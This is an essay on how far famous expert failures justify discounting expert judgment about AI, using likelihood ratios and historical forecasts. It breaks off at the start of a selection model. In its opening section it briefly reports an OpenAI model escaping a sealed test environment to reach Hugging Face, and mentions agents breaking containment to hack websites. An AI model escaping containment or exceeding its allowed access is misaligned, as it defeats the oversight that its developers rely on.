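# When memorable expert failures justify discounting expert judgment about AI

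## The argument from famous expert failures

An argument from expert failure treats past mistakes by experts as a reason to discount what experts say now. To discount a statement is to let it influence one's own belief less than one otherwise would. In disputes about artificial intelligence, people use the argument against researchers who doubt what AI systems will be able to do, against executives who promise a great deal, and against those who warn that the technology could kill everyone. Set out in steps, it runs:

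1. Experts confidently rejected X.
2. X happened.
3. Experts of the same kind now reject Y.
4. So their rejection of Y deserves little weight.

Against enthusiasts or people who raise alarms, the wording changes: the experts predicted X, X did not happen, and now they predict Y.

The first three lines can all be true and the conclusion false. Lines 1 and 2 describe one or a few mistakes, while the conclusion is about how much a listener can learn from an expert's rejection about whether Y is true. The argument therefore depends on an unstated premise that the mistake over X is typical of how such experts judge claims like Y. Someone who has turned down a hundred bad ideas and one good one has also "confidently rejected X". The premise may well hold in a given field, but it is an empirical claim, and remembering X vividly is not evidence for it.

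### One form, opposite conclusions

In his 15 September blog post *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) uses the argument against AI sceptics, including his younger self. He recalls that twenty years ago, computer scientists who found an AI takeover far-fetched would add that there would at least be warning signs. They said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even one of the Clay Millennium Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

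Aaronson writes that both signs have now appeared. An OpenAI model that was supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment reached the data platform Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges* that OpenAI announced a result in early September on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Building on an approach that human mathematicians had pioneered, an OpenAI model proved that a smooth starting flow can develop a singularity in finite time if a smooth external force acts on it. The case without a force was still open when Aaronson wrote. He describes his present view as "merely the conservative, skeptical position of 2006", brought up to date.

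This argument is better than the four lines alone. In Aaronson's telling, the sceptics named their own test in advance, and someone who says "wake me when that happens" is committed to that test however reliable they are in general. But the evidence that they said it is weak. Aaronson writes that his most sceptical colleagues "would've gladly endorsed" the list of signs. He is recalling what people generally thought at the time, without giving names or dates, and a sceptic who never accepted the test is not bound by it.

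Three days later the political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, used the same form of argument to call for less worry. His examples are failed predictions of catastrophic war. After the First World War a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau held that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Alarmists then turned to Japan, China and terrorism, Mueller writes, and when those threats subsided they "were left with AI". The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, adds Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which forecast that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer simulation to support similar fears.

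An anonymous website, the *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, applies the same criticism to enthusiasts. It lists 34 forecasts made between 1958 and 2026, most of them about machines reaching or passing human intelligence, and marks 20 as wrong and 14 as still open. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) criticizes both promoters and alarmists. He says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators, but he gives no count to support either claim.

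So within one week of September 2026, readers could find the same pattern of reasoning used to justify both alarm and calm. Its conclusion depends on which cases a writer chooses, and writers on any side can find cases that support them.

### Terms for weighing an expert's word

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, as giving a credence of more than 10% that AI will kill all humans within the next decade.

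*Deference* means basing one's own credence wholly or partly on what an expert believes. Suppose a reader thinks the chance is 1% and then hears someone with Hubinger's job say 10%. The reader defers fully by moving to 10% and partly by moving to 4%. According to Ball, the US senator Bernie Sanders told a BBC programme that one would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves say such things. Sanders was demanding deference, though he did not say how much.

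The *base rate* is how often claims of a given kind turn out true. If 5 of every 100 announced battery breakthroughs reach the market, then 5% is a sensible credence in the next one before anybody has looked at the chemistry. The *Archive* cannot supply a base rate for AI forecasts because, according to its *Methodology & scope* page, it includes a forecast only if events have falsified it, its maker has retracted it, or its date is still to come. A forecast that came true cannot qualify, so a score of 0 out of 20 follows from the entry rule. Even a sound base rate is only a starting point. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay on why people so often expect technology to destroy civilisation, points out that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which deserves evaluation apart from the trend.

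*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Mueller jokes that if we are all still here in ten years, AI alarmists will be free to announce that they were "90 percent right". The difficulty behind the joke is real, because a single outcome cannot show whether 10% was a good figure. Checking calibration requires collecting many events to which a forecaster gave 10% and seeing whether about one in ten occurred.

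A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be of little use. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

The last term matters most in judging arguments from failure. A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a chemist rejects 90% of the false claims that reach her and 30% of the true ones. The likelihood ratio of her rejection is 30% divided by 90%, or one third. A listener who began with a credence of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, multiplies those odds by one third and gets 1 to 7, a credence of 12.5%. Over a career, the chemist would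 wrongly reject enough true claims to fill a list of famous blunders, but her rejection should still cut the listener's credence by more than half.

By the same arithmetic, ten years of survival would be only weak evidence for one forecaster over another. Someone who says 10% gives survival a probability of 90%, and someone who says 1% gives it 99%, so survival would favour the second person by a ratio of 1.1.

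### Three things "discount" can mean

Writers who say an expert's view deserves little weight seldom say where a listener should place credence instead. The listener has three quite different options.

Confidence in a claim can go back to where it stood before the expert spoke, which is 30% in the chemist's case. That starting point is whatever the rest of the evidence supports, not automatically 50%. To justify ignoring an expert completely, one needs evidence that her verdicts do not track the truth. For example, she might reject 60% of false claims and 60% of true ones, a likelihood ratio of 1. The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, recommends something close to ignoring alarming forecasts from the technology industry. She tells readers to ask who is speaking, what data support the number and who gains if people believe it, and she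 calls our record of predicting disruptive events "Abysmal!" But if nobody can predict disruptive events, that is also a reason to ignore confident forecasts that AI will cause no disruption.

Credence can also move past the starting point, towards the opposite of what the expert said. People slip into this when they treat a sceptic's rejection of a claim as evidence for it. That would be right if the chemist rejected 60% of true claims and only 30% of false ones. The ratio would then be 2, and her "no" would raise the listener's credence from 30% to about 46%. Justifying this shift takes much stronger evidence, because the evidence must show that the expert does worse than guessing. A list of true claims she rejected can't show that, however long it is, because it leaves out the false claims she also rejected.

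Mueller seems to reason this way, from failed alarms to the safety of AI, but his case does not need that inference. If civilisation-ending catastrophes are rare, a listener who ignores the alarmists will still have reason to think one unlikely. That estimate rests on the base rate, and the alarmists' mistakes add no support for it. Mueller also has a separate argument that does not depend on anyone's forecasting record. He takes the Cold War's end, with scarcely a shot fired, to suggest that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to.

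The remaining option is to trust a different adviser. Aaronson does this when he writes that, by any fair accounting, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, was right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in our lifetimes, and that Aaronson and his readers were wrong. Ball also turns to other experts. He cites drug developers' disbelief at the forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, and cognitive scientists' despair when the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton talks about AI and consciousness.

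Shifting trust from one adviser to another requires comparing their records on the same sort of question, and the old adviser's mistakes are at most half of that comparison. Yudkowsky's record depends heavily on the question. The *Archive* includes two of his forecasts and counts both as failures. One was a 2001 guess that a self-improving "seed AI" would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Aaronson credits him with seeing what would matter, but he could have been right about that and badly wrong about when. A listener might reasonably take more guidance from him on the importance of AI than on dates. The drug developers know how long clinical trials take, which is a good reason to hear them on cures, but Ball gives no record of how well they have forecast the effects of AI on their own field.

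### What the expert knows, and what the claim is about

Knowing a field and forecasting it are different skills, and a failure at one is weak evidence about the other. A clear example is the technology columnist David Pogue's 2006 forecast in the *New York Times* that Apple would probably never make a mobile phone. He reasoned that Steve Jobs would not tolerate the control that phone carriers then held over every handset's design. Pogue was right about Jobs, but he did not foresee that a carrier, Cingular, would give up that control in return for a five-year exclusive deal. He knew how the industry worked at the time, but his forecast also depended on whether someone would change it.

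The same gap exists in AI. Engineers who train models may be the best available source on what those models do today and how they fail, but a date for human-level AI or a probability of extinction also depends on money, politics, regulation and discoveries that nobody has made yet. Ball fairly complains that no one seems curious how Hubinger arrived at his 10%. That is a reason to ask for the derivation, but it doesn't show that outsiders' estimates are any better, which Ball would need to show to support the claim that industry work makes people *less* reliable.

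Claims about AI also divide by subject. A *capability claim* is about what AI systems can do, or when they will be able to do it. One example is Hassabis's forecast that human-level general intelligence will arrive around 2030, plus or minus a year, a forecast the *Archive* lists as open. A *risk claim*, such as Hubinger's 10%, is about the probability or size of harm from AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar distinction in May 2026, when he conceded that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected. According to the *Archive*, he said that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" on the technology and "pretty wrong" on its social and economic impact. Whether his record looks good or bad would therefore depend on which of the two one scored.

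Arguments from failure often cite one kind of mistake to support a conclusion about the opposite kind. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, Miron lists three people who underrated a technology: the astronomer Clifford Stoll on the internet, the economist Paul Krugman on its economic effect, and Microsoft's Steve Ballmer on the iPhone. He then concludes that catastrophic predictions about new technologies overestimate the harm. But all three predicted that the technology would not amount to much, so their mistakes are, if anything, a reason to be wary of people who say the same about AI. Of the cases Miron gives, only the 1960s panic over automation and mass unemployment fits his conclusion.

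Aaronson moves in the other direction, from evidence of capability (a proof about fluid equations) to a conclusion about danger ("time to panic"). The escape to Hugging Face comes closer to connecting the two, but people interpret it differently. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, points out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. She reads the episode mainly as evidence about OpenAI's security, but it can also be evidence of what the model was able to do once it had the chance.

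### The order of work

The first step in judging one of these arguments is to check the cases, since some have no evidence behind them. Pogue reports that this is true of perhaps the most quoted bad technology prediction of all, Bill Gates's remark that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody. The second step is to correct for selection, because whoever compiled the list was looking for failures. The third is to score the experts' whole record, including the false claims they rightly rejected and the true ones they accepted. This gives the two rates needed for a likelihood ratio, which can be used to set how much weight their judgment gets. The last step is to check whether the record consists of claims like the one in dispute and, if it does, to apply the weight to that claim. A weight based on forecasts of benchmark scores may not hold for a forecast of human extinction.

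## Checking whether a remembered failure is what it seems

Before a famous failure can count in an argument about experts, it has to get through five questions.

1. Did the person say it?
2. Was the subject within their expertise?
3. Was it a forecast, or a remark about the methods of the time?
4. What confidence did they state?
5. Did it fail on the evidence of its day, or through something nobody could have known?

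If the person never made the remembered statement, there is no failure to count. If the case fails any of the other checks, someone usually still made a mistake, but it isn't the one people remember, and it is often evidence about a different group of people.

### Whose words, and whose subject

People credit Thomas J. Watson, the long-time head of IBM, with saying in 1943 that there was a world market for perhaps five computers, but nobody has produced a speech, letter or minute in which he says it. The number may come from his son, Thomas Watson Jr., who told IBM's shareholders in 1953 that the company had gone out expecting orders for five of a new machine and had come home with eighteen. If so, the line began as a sales estimate for a single model, and Watson Jr. mentioned it only to say that orders had exceeded it. Like the 640K remark attributed to Bill Gates, it shouldn't be used as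 evidence about expert judgment.

The evidence for Admiral William Leahy's failed prediction is better. Harry Truman wrote in his memoirs, ten years later, that Leahy told him in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off, and that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". This is one man's recollection, but Truman was there and Leahy's own memoirs record doubts about the weapon, so Leahy probably did say it, and without qualification. However, his expertise didn't extend to atomic bombs. He had been a naval ordnance officer and knew chemical explosives, while an atomic bomb works by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium.

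The philosopher Ballantyne (2019) calls this *epistemic trespassing*, or passing judgment on questions outside one's own field. He ties expertise to a particular time and field, and defines a field as "an extremely narrow set of questions" (quoted in *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*). Trespassers are often distinguished. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, by Ballantyne and Dunning, gives the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who championed vitamin C against the view of medical experts.

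Because Leahy was speaking outside his expertise, his mistake supports deferring to experts, which is the opposite of what people use it to argue. The physicists building the atomic bomb had the relevant expertise and expected it to work, so a listener who deferred to them would have been right.

A narrow definition of a field is open to abuse, because after any failure someone can redraw the field to exclude whoever failed, and then experts never fail. The way to avoid this is to decide what expertise a claim requires before looking at how the claim turned out. Trespassing can also be defensible. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that this is true more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided the outsiders have relevant skills and evidence and a good sense of how and to whom they should defer. By Truman's account, Leahy showed no sign of deferring to the physicists.

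### Rutherford and Newcomb on what known methods could do

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later a nuclear reactor was running in Chicago. Rutherford was speaking about his own subject, and there is no doubt that he said something of the kind.

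The *Times* printed a fuller version the next day, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces. In it, Rutherford first makes a narrower claim about the new accelerator of John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, which fired protons at light elements. He says that "in these processes" one might sometimes get out much more energy than the proton had supplied, but on average one could not expect to gain energy this way. He was right about that, because so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the hits released. *Advent calendar #23* compares getting energy this way to making antimatter at CERN to run an engine.

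Reports soon dropped the restriction to protons. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature* signed "A. F.", has Rutherford warning people who look for power in atomic transmutations that such hopes are "the merest moonshine". A telegram of about fifty words reached New Zealand by 13 September, and *Marsh of Science* (1933), in the Evening Star, said experiments had "proved to be moonshine" the hope of releasing the atom's energy.

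Even in context, Rutherford was only partly right. He was right about bombarding atoms with protons, but he generalised too far. Even in the *Times*, his moonshine sentence covers the transformation of atoms in general, and he knew that protons were not the only projectile. The *Nature* report of the same talk calls it certain that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research". A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Before the end of 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, whom the moonshine remark had annoyed, had already thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, although nobody knew until the end of 1938 that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron strikes it.

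Rutherford may also not have believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin, quoted in Backreaction, thinks that Rutherford saw the prospect of a terrible weapon and talked atomic energy down to postpone it. If so, the remark is a reason to worry about experts' candour but is no evidence about their judgment. However, Jenkin is inferring this motive, and Rutherford's words make sense without it.

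The astronomer Simon Newcomb also limited his claim about flying machines to known means, but it was still wrong. In the first years of the twentieth century he argued that no combination of known substances, known machinery and known forms of force could make a practical machine for flying long distances. He thought a machine large enough to carry a man would be too heavy for its wings, because weight grows with the cube of a machine's size and wing area only with the square. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 on wood, wire, cloth and a petrol engine. Newcomb had ruled out the approach that worked, whereas Rutherford's claim about protons did not cover the route that led to atomic power.

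There was also evidence against Newcomb at the time, because Samuel Langley had flown an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile in 1896. Newcomb's scaling argument shows that size has some limit but not where that limit falls, which was a question for engineers. He was confident and wrong, but he was an astronomer writing about engineering.

### Fermi's ten percent and Kelvin's unknown source

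Early in 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, Szilard urged colleagues to take the chance of a chain reaction seriously. By Szilard's later account, Enrico Fermi first answered "Nuts!" and then explained that there was a remote possibility, which he put at ten percent. Isidor Rabi, another physicist, replied that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. In December 1942, Fermi led the team that ran the first reactor.

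Fermi had given a chain reaction a 10% chance, not ruled it out, although people tell this as a story about a great physicist who was wrong about his own subject. By the likelihood ratio, the reactor's success favours a colleague who had said 50% over Fermi by 5 to 1, and favours Fermi over one who had said 1% by 10 to 1. It counts modestly against Fermi and much more against anyone who had called a chain reaction impossible. Rabi objected to the word "remote", and he had a point, because the word can lead people to ignore a probability that they would act on if they heard the number.

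In 1862, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought it "most probable" that the Sun had not lit the Earth for 100 million years, and "almost certain" that it had not done so for 500 million. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, more than nine times the limit he was almost certain of. Kelvin was a founder of thermodynamics, so the Sun's heat was within his field. His calculation assumed that the Sun shone on energy left over from its contraction. Nobody then knew of nuclear fusion, which physicists worked out only in the 1920s and 1930s.

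Kelvin knew that he might be missing something, even though this looks like a case of something nobody could have known. He wrote that the Earth's inhabitants could not count on the Sun's heat for many million years longer "unless sources now unknown to us" existed. He attached that condition only to the Sun's future. But an unknown source that could keep the Sun burning could also have kept it burning in the past, so the same doubt should have weakened his "almost certain" claim about its past.

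Evidence from another field pointed the same way. James explains in *Thermodynamics and Sources of Solar Heat, 1846-1862* that Kelvin was attacking Charles Darwin's estimate that the Weald, a region of southern England, was 300 million years old. Darwin's figure was crude, and he dropped it from later editions of the *Origin of Species*. Still, geology and physics were in conflict, so at least one of them was incomplete. Kelvin's calculation was sound given its assumption, but he assigned too little probability to the assumption being false. A listener can correct for that kind of mistake without ignoring the calculation.

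### What the founders of AI forecast

Muehlhauser (2016) did much of this checking for AI in a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He read histories of the field and tracked down the original sources of many published predictions to read them in context. He found that hype about AI did peak between about 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much hype the best-known predictions contain.

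One of those predictions was a clear failure even when reported accurately. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. He was talking about his own field, and he gave a date without hedging. Computers took forty years to beat the world chess champion. The programs of 1957 could barely get through a game, so no evidence at the time justified his certainty that ten years would be enough.

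Simon's other famous prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser also quotes the surrounding passage, in which Simon expects people to keep a comparative advantage in handling rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem-solving and in face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level machines. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years, if it came within the century at all.

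Muehlhauser's defence of Simon works only in part. Comparative advantage belongs to whoever gives up least by doing a job, so people can have it even if machines could do every job better. The context therefore justifies Simon's moderate forecast about occupations, but not the technical claim next to it. Good's forecast also missed, but its range was wide enough for a reader in 1959 to see how little he claimed to know.

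A 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach quotes Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a 1997 interview called the quotation "made up". His denial alone proves little, since he had good reason to disown the line. But Darrach's article is unreliable in ways anyone can check. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald", misspells the name of the robot it profiles, and claims that the robot was nearly ready to roam the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Another researcher, Bert Raphael, also complained of imaginary quotations.

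Darrach also wrote that the other researchers he asked all agreed such a machine was coming, and that fifteen years was a common guess. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered, 27% expected adult human-level systems within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

The disputed quotation still circulates. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists it among 23 missed forecasts, with a note that Minsky disputed it. The quotation isn't needed to show that Minsky was too optimistic, because he wrote in his own 1967 book that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That forecast also failed, on any ordinary reading of "generation", but it missed by much less than the disputed forecast of three to eight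 years.

### Judging a forecast without its ending

The question about the evidence available at the time is the hardest of the five, because we already know how the prediction turned out. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, developed a procedure for answering it and tried it on five cases. They start by restating the prediction as a claim that events could falsify, without making it stronger or weaker than its author did. They identify its hidden assumptions and classify it by what supports it, such as a causal model, a trend, a philosophical argument or someone's judgment. If it depends on an expert's judgment, they ask whether experts do well at that kind of task. The most important condition is quick feedback, and forecasts of human-level AI get almost none. They then try to assess the claim using only what people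 knew at the time, disregarding the author's later explanations of what he had meant.

The first case Armstrong and colleagues examine is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers had built computers and founded information theory, they broke the problem into parts, and they could point to earlier successes. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, but was very wrong. They find one warning that was visible in 1955. The IBM 701, which one of the organisers had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

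However, "very wrong" is a harsh verdict on the proposal. It claimed that ten people could make "a significant advance" on one or more of its problems in a summer, which is much less than solving them. Under the paper's own rule against strengthening a claim, the failure is smaller than its reputation suggests.

Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in *Alchemy and AI*. He had no background in computing, and Armstrong and colleagues class him as an intelligent outsider. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language, context and the unconscious part of recognising objects. He was right about all this, often for the right reasons. But he also suggested that AI was near its limits and that further progress needed "non-digital automata". By 2014 digital machines could beat everyone at chess and translate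 most passages understandably, and the language models of 2026 do far more, still on digital hardware.

People who score Dreyfus's predictions disagree about chess. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with seeing that decent chess computers were a long way off. Keenable says he argued that computers could not play competent chess at all, and counts that as a failure because he lost to the program MacHack in 1967. The score depends on which version of the claim one uses, since a program that beats a philosopher is still far from one that beats a grandmaster. Dreyfus also doesn't fit any simple rule about people who make claims outside their field. Armstrong and colleagues think that people in 1965 had good reasons to find him implausible, but that the computer scientists should still have allowed for the possibility that he was partly right.

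A forecaster's score also depends on who does the scoring. Armstrong and colleagues split the forecasts for 2009 in inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers rated the statements true or weakly true 42% of the time, which Armstrong and colleagues call impressive for such specific claims. Assessments Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 in one case and 127 out of 147 in another.

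### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The remark is on video, and the economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers that nobody on stage objected. According to the transcript in MRI Questions' *Is the Singularity Near*, Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might be ten.

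Later versions of the forecast differ from the original. Keenable's list gives it a deadline of 2021, which leaves out the second five years. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* says he predicted that AI would do everything radiologists can do. Hinton's own account differs too. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he recalled predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. He also said he had thought of it as just a lecture at a hospital, not a public statement. But the recording is of a conference talk, in which he mentions having already said the same thing at a hospital.

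Gans separates two claims in Hinton's remark. The first, a forecast that AI would take over the diagnostic task, was within Hinton's expertise. The second, the advice to stop training radiologists, also depended on questions outside his expertise: how radiologists spend their time, how regulators and insurers behave, and what happens to demand when scans get cheaper.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist's figure that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. There were 7,469 openings in May 2026, and average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of about 600 imaging workers, but those are the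 technologists who operate the scanners, not the radiologists Hinton was talking about.

Hinton could have learned in 2016, by asking at any hospital, that radiologists do more than interpret scans. He now explains that his picture of the job came from a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. Diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time, according to an essay by Deena Mousa that Gans discusses.

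The forecast about reading scans is harder to score. It was wrong after five years. After ten, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that find abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and some that draft preliminary interpretations. Employment figures can't show how good this software is, because Medicare and Medicaid pay for a study only if a licensed physician does the final read. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may turn out to be right about the direction, but the timing was part of his forecast, which called it "completely obvious" that this would happen within five years.

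### Which cases survive

None of the six older cases shows a specialist confidently rejecting something within their specialty when the evidence already supported it, which is what the argument from failure requires to work against sceptics. Rutherford and Kelvin come closest. Among the AI cases, the clearest failure is Simon's chess forecast, which was too optimistic about AI.

| Case | Does it survive? | What it is evidence of |
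|---|---|---|
| Watson, five computers | No; nobody has found him saying it | Nothing about experts |
| Leahy, atomic bomb | Yes, as a trespasser's mistake | The risk of relying on expertise from a neighbouring field |
| Rutherford, atomic energy | In part; he was right about proton beams | Specialists stretching a sound verdict on one method to cover all methods |
| Newcomb, flying machines | Yes, though outside his field | An outsider's general argument overriding engineering evidence |
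| Fermi, chain reaction | No; he said 10% | How people misread a low probability as a denial |
| Kelvin, age of the Sun | Yes, as overconfidence | Too little allowance for unknown causes |
| Simon, 1957, chess in ten years | Yes | Overoptimism about dates among AI's founders |
| Simon, 1960, "any work" | In part; his forecast about jobs was moderate | Overoptimism about capability, which retelling enlarges |
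| Minsky, 1970, three to eight years | No; use his 1967 forecast instead | Unreliable reporting |
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | In part; it promised an advance, not a solution | How poorly credentials predict accuracy when feedback is missing |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | In part; right about the obstacles, wrong about the limits | A critic can find real problems and still underrate later progress |
| Hinton, 2016, reading scans | Yes on timing; open on direction | Overconfidence about dates within one's own field |
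| Hinton, 2016, stop training | Yes | AI scientists' weakness on jobs, which depend on much besides capability |

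## Correcting for the way failures are remembered

Checking a case can confirm that an expert made the mistake people remember, but it can't show how many other judgments the same expert got right. People hear far less about those. They retell the story of an expert rejecting an idea when the idea later succeeds, which is why histories of aviation mention Simon Newcomb's doubts about flying machines. They have little reason to bring up a rejection again if nothing came of the idea.

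The French Academy of Sciences dismissed claims both wrongly and rightly within a few years. In 1772 Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues told it that a stone farm workers had seen fall from the sky was ordinary rock struck by lightning. It was a meteorite, and the report still turns up in lists of expert blunders. In 1775 the Academy announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including squaring the circle. Nineteenth-century mathematicians proved that the geometry problems have no solution with ruler and compass, and the conservation of energy rules out the machines. The 1775 decision was therefore right about every such submission the Academy would ever get, but few people have heard of it.

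### Why mistakes come to mind

People often estimate how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played people recordings of 39 names. Half of the recordings named 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other half named 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Some listeners wrote down the names they could remember, which on average included 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

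Another of their studies suggests why correct dismissals are hard to count from memory. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. Similarly, most people can name the aeroplane or the iPhone when asked for things that experts said would never work. Few could name ten inventions that experts correctly dismissed, although failed inventions greatly outnumber successful ones.

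News coverage also favours dramatic cases. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) made 106 pairs out of 41 causes of death and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose it. More than two thirds of each group thought homicide was more common than suicide, although it was 23% less common. The researchers found that the local newspaper had reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides over 184 days.

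Warning people about the bias did not help. In a later experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group that publicity and vividness distort such judgments and asked them to resist this. A second group judged the same 31 pairs without the warning. The warned group did best on 10 pairs, the unwarned group on 12 and the original participants on 9. Knowing that blunders are memorable is therefore probably not enough to correct for the bias.

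However, later evidence casts doubt on the claim that newspaper coverage distorts people's beliefs about causes of death. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later datasets from Germany and Switzerland. In all three, the media covered dramatic deaths out of proportion to their number, but only the 1978 participants overestimated dramatic deaths compared with undramatic ones. The combined data favoured the hypothesis of no such overestimation by about 7 to 1. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of in their own social circles, and they seemed to discount what they had learned from the media.

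None of these experiments was about experts, so the comforting result may not apply to judgments of experts. Almost everyone knows people who have died, but few people outside a field know of many routine judgments by its experts, so outsiders have less to weigh against the published stories.

Knowing the outcome can also make each remembered mistake look worse. For his 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814, and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been, given the account. Some students read only the account, while others also read a final sentence saying that one of the four outcomes had happened, whether or not it really had. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage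 points on average. For a British victory, the figure rose from 34% to 57%.

On average, reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose someone would have agreed with Enrico Fermi in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction had a 10% chance. Doubling the odds raises that person's estimate to 18%, so Fermi now looks too sceptical to them, even though they would have said the same thing. In two further experiments, people who knew the outcome overestimated how much they would have known without being told, and how much others had known. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats this as a form of overconfidence, because people who underestimate how much the past surprised them will expect too few surprises in future.

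The replications are mixed. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online index of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) found the bias in 890 people, with an average difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Counting successes and failures is a poor way to combine these results, since a study that is too small can miss a real effect. A 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. The bias is probably real, but the doubling of odds is one paper's average and shouldn't be used as a standard correction.

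### What a list of famous failures can reveal

A simple model shows how much this selection matters. Suppose experts in one field are wrong in 5% of their judgments and experts in another are wrong in 40%. Suppose also that one error in 10 becomes famous, compared with one success in 1,000, so an error is 100 times as likely as a success to become famous.

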